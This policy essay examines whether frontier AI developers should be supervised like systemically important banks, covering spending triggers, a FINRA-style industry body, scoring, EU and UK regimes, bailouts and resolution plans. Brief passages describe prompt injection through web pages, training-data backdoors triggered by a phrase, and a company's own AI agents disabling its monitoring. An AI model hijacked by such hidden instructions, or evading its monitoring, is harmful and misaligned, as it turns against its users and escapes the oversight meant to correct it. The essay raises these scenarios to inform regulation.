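Some risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with it. Each might be tolerable alone, but together they could pose a serious threat that a regulator assessing them separately could miss.

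Ball and Ramakrishnan use finance as a precedent for regulating frontier AI. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Regulators therefore supervise the bank itself, with requirements that depend partly on its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is closer to banking, because developers keep changing their systems and users keep finding new ways to attack them.

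Their sample statute would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models counts, so a company that spends heavily on software for reading medical scans would not be covered. Because planned spending also counts, the statute can cover a new company before it has trained anything.

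Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration, and suggest that Congress could choose a different amount, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a model test. They expect a company trigger to need updating less often than a model trigger, which is plausible, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models. But as AI budgets grow, a fixed dollar amount will cover companies that are far from the frontier. It could also miss a small company that finds a much cheaper way to build a powerful model, a problem similar to the one they raise about compute.

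Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that companies would evade the test by splitting their research spending among several subsidiaries, each below $1 billion. They reply that the law already deals with this elsewhere. Banking regulators look at who controls a group of companies, and courts can disregard the separation between a company and its owners when the owners abuse it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025, so a sudden reorganization by one of them would be obvious. This reply works well against splitting spending among subsidiaries, but it has less force against a company that moves its research abroad or buys models from a partner it doesn't control.

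If the ability to help someone make a biological weapon spreads to cheap models behind the frontier, supervising the biggest spenders will not contain it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer. A second set of rules for companies might work while the dangerous models come from a manageable number of firms, but they doubt the number would stay manageable. Restrictions on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading developers would need supervision anyway, since their systems would still pose risks that cheaper ones don't.

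The paper says much less about what a covered company should have to do. It supports some form of disclosure but describes a range of possible duties without endorsing a particular set. The lightest option would require a developer to report at regular intervals on the dangerous capabilities it has found and how it tested for them, and to report major decisions made between those dates. Regulators would then not have to decide whether an updated system counts as a new model. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest options are operating licenses and continuous inspections, as at nuclear power plants. People who accept the paper's argument for a company trigger could therefore still want very different laws.

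### An industry body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Brokers must join FINRA, the industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Thomas proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed a version in July and said he wanted it running before the end of the year.

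A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA that would report to the SEC. Bessent also chairs FSOC, so his involvement suggests that even officials who know financial designation well may look to other kinds of financial regulation for a model.

Thomas doubts that the SEC is suited to be the supervisor. It has long experience with bodies like FINRA, but it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks committees of agencies such as FSOC have proved cumbersome. He would build the supervisor from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already evaluates AI models.

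The body would regulate any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize this kind of model-based threshold, although they accept a model trigger combined with company-wide duties as a possible first step. Under Thomas's plan, the body would update the number and eventually replace it with a test of capability. It could also designate companies case by case if they had plainly arranged their affairs to avoid the rules, which is the part of the plan closest to FSOC's power under section 113.

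Thomas's plan is the most specific about duties. Models would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, even for internal use only. The body's staff would audit developers from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the government supervisor could suspend a model or levy large fines. A charge on compute providers would fund the body, including cloud companies that train no models and so would not be members.

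Companies could write rules that suit themselves. To prevent this, Thomas would give independent governors a majority on the board and have the government set the membership threshold, because existing members could otherwise set it to keep out rivals or burden them. The supervisor could also write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline. These safeguards depend on a supervisor willing to use its powers, and Thomas accepts that any federal agency will now be under the president's political control.

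At the end of July, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the Bessent plan. Thomas says the president could start a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, which lets competing companies cooperate for national defense, and limit federal AI purchases to developers that follow the plan's standards. Compulsory membership and binding rules would need a statute. Trump's support is doubtful. *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) criticized him in September for saying that no regulation is needed. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), but they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

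## Whether systemic importance carries over from banks to AI developers

People who call an AI developer systemically important may mean that its financial collapse would hurt markets, that too many users depend on its service, or that its models could cause a catastrophe. Any of these can be true without the others. If a developer went bankrupt, its lenders could lose billions while a new owner kept the service running without interruption. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that a cloud outage disrupted many financial firms in October 2025. The provider was not in financial trouble. A developer might also remain profitable after its model helped someone build a biological weapon.

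| Meaning | Bank requirements that fit | Bank requirements that fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| Financial collapse would hurt markets | Capital, loss-absorbing debt, liquidity, financial stress tests | Few, though developers are less exposed to runs |
| Users depend on the service | Resolution plans, risk management, examinations | Capital, unless the service stops because the money ran out |
| Models could cause catastrophic harm | Examinations, internal controls, governance | Capital, liquidity, loss-absorbing debt |

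### The case for treating developers like banks

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is mainly about dependence. They imagine an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, companies and government agencies use, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page that make AI agents act against their users, or plant training data that makes the model malfunction months later, when a particular phrase appears. Because all the customers run the same model, one flaw could cause failures across the economy, even if the model has no special ability to cause catastrophes.

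In 2008 distress spread from firm to firm, but a flaw in a shared model would already be in every customer's systems when an attacker found it. The flaw could also spread within the developer, since companies use their models to build new ones and to watch for security breaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that safety requires monitoring the company continuously, which is what supervisors do with banks. Like a bank, a developer that maximises its own profit has too little reason to prevent damage to others.

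There is evidence that failures at technology suppliers reach financial firms. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, reported that outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the EU's first annual report on them. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* attributes about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks to outside suppliers. Both figures cover suppliers of every kind, so they don't show how much of the danger comes from AI.

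The argument about financial collapse is weaker for any single developer. AI developers don't take deposits, so a run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank is unlikely. But their losses could still spread. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, describes chipmakers and cloud companies that buy shares in AI developers, which then spend the money on those companies' products. If a chipmaker puts $10 billion into a developer that fails, it loses both its investment and a large customer. Private credit funds, which invest partly on behalf of pension savers and life insurers, also finance data centers.

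Ramzanali cites J.P. Morgan analysts who expected $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and thought the industry would need $650 billion of annual revenue to justify it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $17 billion in revenue in 2025, although by March 2026 each had reported annualized revenue of about $19 billion. Ramzanali thinks a loss of confidence could stay mostly within the technology industry, as in 2000, or spread to the whole economy, as in 2008.

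The financial risk comes from the AI investment boom as a whole. If investors lost faith in AI, every developer's funding would shrink at once, and having the largest one hold extra capital wouldn't help much. Regulators could probably do more through the banks and insurers that financed the boom, many of which they already supervise.

### Objections to the transfer

Capital is central to the bank regime, but it mainly protects a firm's creditors. Suppose a developer has $50 billion of shareholders' money and its model contributes to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. If courts took the full $50 billion, the victims would recover 5 cents on the dollar. Doubling the capital would raise this to 10 cents. More capital might make shareholders more careful, since they would have more to lose, but it would not make the model itself safer.

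Supporters of designation can reply that examinations, internal controls and governance rules don't depend on a balance sheet. Supervisors could also adapt stress tests to ask what would happen if a thief copied the company's most capable model or if the company's own AI agents disabled its monitoring. I think this reply mostly succeeds, but it offers no substitute for a capital surcharge, which gives a bank a reason to become less dangerous without anyone telling it how. An equivalent charge for AI developers would have to rise with the danger of their models, which nobody can yet measure well enough.

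Model size is also a poor guide to dangerous capability, as o1-mini showed, and a developer can run hundreds of small models together on one task. Small developers can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model whatever happens to the company. Although designating large developers would not stop smaller ones from developing dangerous capabilities, it can still be worthwhile if the large developers reach new capabilities first, because examiners would get early warning of what smaller developers may soon be able to do.

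Another objection is that systemic importance has no agreed measure for AI. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, review scholarship that finds the concept much vaguer in AI law than in finance, where regulators have clearer mandates and indicators. They propose judging systemic risk by how large the harm is, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual losses, whether it is reversible, and how it could cascade. These criteria are sensible but don't yet produce a numerical score.

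Bank regulators had no official G-SIB score before the financial crisis either, and FSOC still designates firms without numerical thresholds. The lack of an agreed way to measure AI developers' systemic importance is therefore a reason to start by collecting data, but only a weak reason to do nothing. It is a stronger objection to rules that impose heavy requirements based on small differences in a score.

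Designation could also entrench the largest companies, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue and because customers may see designation as a mark of quality. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold spares startups the compliance cost, but it would not remove the reputational advantage. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a related worry that regulators' dependence on large companies' expertise and infrastructure will give those companies more influence over the rules.

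### Scoring a developer like a bank

The five G-SIB categories can be adapted to AI. The table lists a proposed indicator for each category and applies it to two invented companies, one a leading developer and the other a small developer that publishes its model weights. The percentages are shares of the total for a sample of 20 developers.

| Category | Possible indicator | Do data exist? | Leading developer | Small open-weight developer |
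|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Compute used to serve customers | Companies know; outsiders estimate | 22% | 0.1% |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Use outside the home country | Companies know; they publish little | 24% | 0.1% |
| Interconnectedness | Debts, compute contracts and cross-shareholdings | Partly, in listed companies' accounts | 18% | 0.2% |
| Substitutability | Critical customers unable to switch within a week | No; customers would have to test it | 10% | 0% |
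| Complexity | AI agents with access to other companies' systems | No common count | 16% | 0.1% |
| **Score** | Average, in basis points | | **1,800** | **10** |

The bank threshold of 130 would make little sense for AI developers. Scores across a sample add up to about 10,000, so the average is roughly 133 among 75 banks but would be 500 among 20 developers. Even with a new threshold, one large entrant could noticeably lower every other developer's score because the sample is so small. Developers could also manage their figures before the measurement date, as banks do.

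The score identifies reasonably well a company whose failure would disrupt many others. It would be more useful if customers tested how long they need to switch developers, because a developer with many users and good substitutes may matter less than a smaller one whose products are built into hospital or payment systems.

The score can be low even when the risk of catastrophic harm is high. The small developer gets zero for substitutability because its users can run the model themselves or find another host. That protects them if the company closes, but it also means nobody can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Most use of the model would not appear in the data, since it happens on other people's computers. A developer that keeps a very powerful model for internal use would also score low, because it has no customers for that model.

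The score would also miss flaws that several developers share. Hacker and colleagues warn that models built on similar data or designs can fail together. Ten developers might each score below the threshold even though the same attack works on all their models.

### The loss estimate a court might demand

FSOC lost the MetLife case to the objection that it had listed exposures without estimating losses. A regulator that designated an AI developer case by case could face the same objection. Suppose customers make $4 billion of sales a day through one developer's models, and the service stops for ten days. The exposure is $40 billion. But if half of the affected sales resume through other suppliers after the first day, the interrupted sales total $22 billion. If customers later recover half of those, the lasting loss is $11 billion.

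That is less than 0.05 percent of a year's US output, which is far from severe damage to the economy. To justify designation, the regulator would have to show further effects, such as payments that fail or hospitals that can't treat patients, and explain why backup arrangements wouldn't prevent them. It could estimate these effects from past outages and switching tests.

An estimate for catastrophic misuse would be much harder to defend, because there is no record of similar disasters to base a probability on. A court that required an assessment of likelihood, costs and benefits could find any such estimate arbitrary.

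Congress could avoid much of this by writing the trigger into the law. A company that spends more than a set amount would be covered without any official having to predict the damage it might do. The law could also state that the regulator need not estimate a probability.

### Existing rules for critical suppliers and powerful AI models

The UK and the EU already designate technology companies because financial firms depend on them. The EU also classifies some AI models as having systemic risk, regardless of any connection to finance.

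| Regime | What makes a company or model important | Covered so far | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | A failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system | Nine companies | Manage risks to critical services, test them and report incidents |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Systemic importance to finance, role in essential activities, lack of alternatives | 19 companies | Provide information, accept inspections and respond to recommendations |
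| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Models that meet the test | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain security |

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties. The statutory test includes how much a supplier's services matter to essential activities (HM Treasury, 2024). The first designations, of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle subsidiaries, took effect on July 13, 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

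These suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, similar to the principles for regulated financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. They must also test scenarios, report incidents in stages, assess themselves and undergo reviews by outside experts, according to Daniel Thomas's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The regulators supervise only the services that matter to finance, and the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that designation is not the same as authorisation. Regulators review each designation periodically and can recommend that the Treasury end it.

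The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts, and the EU authorities used these to find the suppliers on which many firms depend, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. Suppliers could respond before the final decision to designate them as critical, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025). A similar register for hospitals, power companies and government agencies would supply much of the data that an AI substitutability score lacks.

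The 19 suppliers do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, but officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps direct DORA oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, though the authorities have set no timetable. Their interest is consistent with the worry that designation can serve as a mark of quality, but the companies may also prefer answering to one supervisor over answering separate questions from every bank.

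Cross-border enforcement could be difficult. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that EU regulators could still have limited control over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The same problem would arise with an AI developer whose models and senior engineers are in California.

The EU AI Act comes closer to addressing catastrophic harm. It defines systemic risk by the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, their effect on the EU market and how harm can spread to products built on them. The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using criteria that include its number of users. The Act doesn't require developers of models with systemic risk to hold capital or prepare a resolution plan.

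Hacker and colleagues think this definition is too narrow. It could miss a small model embedded deep in critical infrastructure and cover one that took enormous compute to train but has few users. They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which places duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and lists the kinds of harm they must assess. They are right that the definition measures dependence poorly. But a model with few users could still enable a catastrophe if one of them is trying to build a weapon, so dependence and dangerous capability need separate tests.

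### Whether governments would rescue an AI developer

In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail. He said the industry had grown large enough for policymakers to discuss it at the level of the whole economy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*, reports his question alongside nearly $2.4 trillion of AI spending commitments by large technology companies. Schmid's question was about the sector, so it doesn't imply that any one developer is too big to fail.

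Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, called on Congress in November to make clear that no AI company is too big to fail and that taxpayers will not fund a bailout. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer's report for the Open Markets Institute, likewise urges policymakers to prepare to resist bailout demands if the AI market collapses.

Ramzanali also opposes bailouts but leaves room for relief that gives the public something in return, such as shares in the company. The government took a nearly 80 percent stake in AIG when it rescued the company in 2008. Such terms make a rescue less generous to shareholders, but lenders may still expect to be repaid, so much of the moral hazard remains.

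As with banks, an official list of important AI developers could strengthen the expectation of a rescue, but doing without a list wouldn't remove it. Ramzanali notes that companies have already suggested government support, and a government whose own agencies depend on a developer's models would have a reason to keep it running. Schiff's promise will be more believable if officials can let a developer fail without losing services people need.

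Ramzanali proposes turning data centers that lose their owners into a public cloud, and separating the companies that build AI models from those that own data centers. He compares this separation to the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking. Separation would make a failing developer easier to disentangle from its suppliers, but it could also leave developers without a rich parent company to absorb their losses.

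### What a resolution plan would have to cover

A resolution plan for an AI developer would first have to settle who gets the model weights. In an ordinary bankruptcy, creditors want the highest price, but the highest bidder might be a foreign government's front company or a buyer with poor security. The plan would need a list of acceptable buyers, a way to value the weights without copying them widely, and someone with the authority to block a sale.

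Keeping the service running would take money as well as the model weights. A developer that rents its computing power can't serve customers once the cloud provider cuts it off. If the bill is $3 billion a month and a transfer takes three months, the plan has to provide $9 billion that other creditors can't claim. A liquidity requirement, one of the more useful tools AI supervision could borrow from banking, could ensure that the developer holds this money. Contracts would also have to let a new operator take over the computing capacity, and critical customers would need tested ways to switch.

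Security might fail before the service does, because the engineers who protect the weights and monitor misuse can leave as soon as they expect the company to collapse. The plan would have to fund bonuses for them to stay, and specify who controls customers' data, records of past incidents and the agents already working in other companies' systems.

Banking authorities usually want a failed bank's essential services to continue, but officials may need to stop an AI model quickly if attackers are using it or its developer can no longer control it. A plan for these cases should explain how to stop the model, which customers need warning and what replaces it. Such a plan would not work for weights that the developer has already published, since users can keep running the model after the company is gone.
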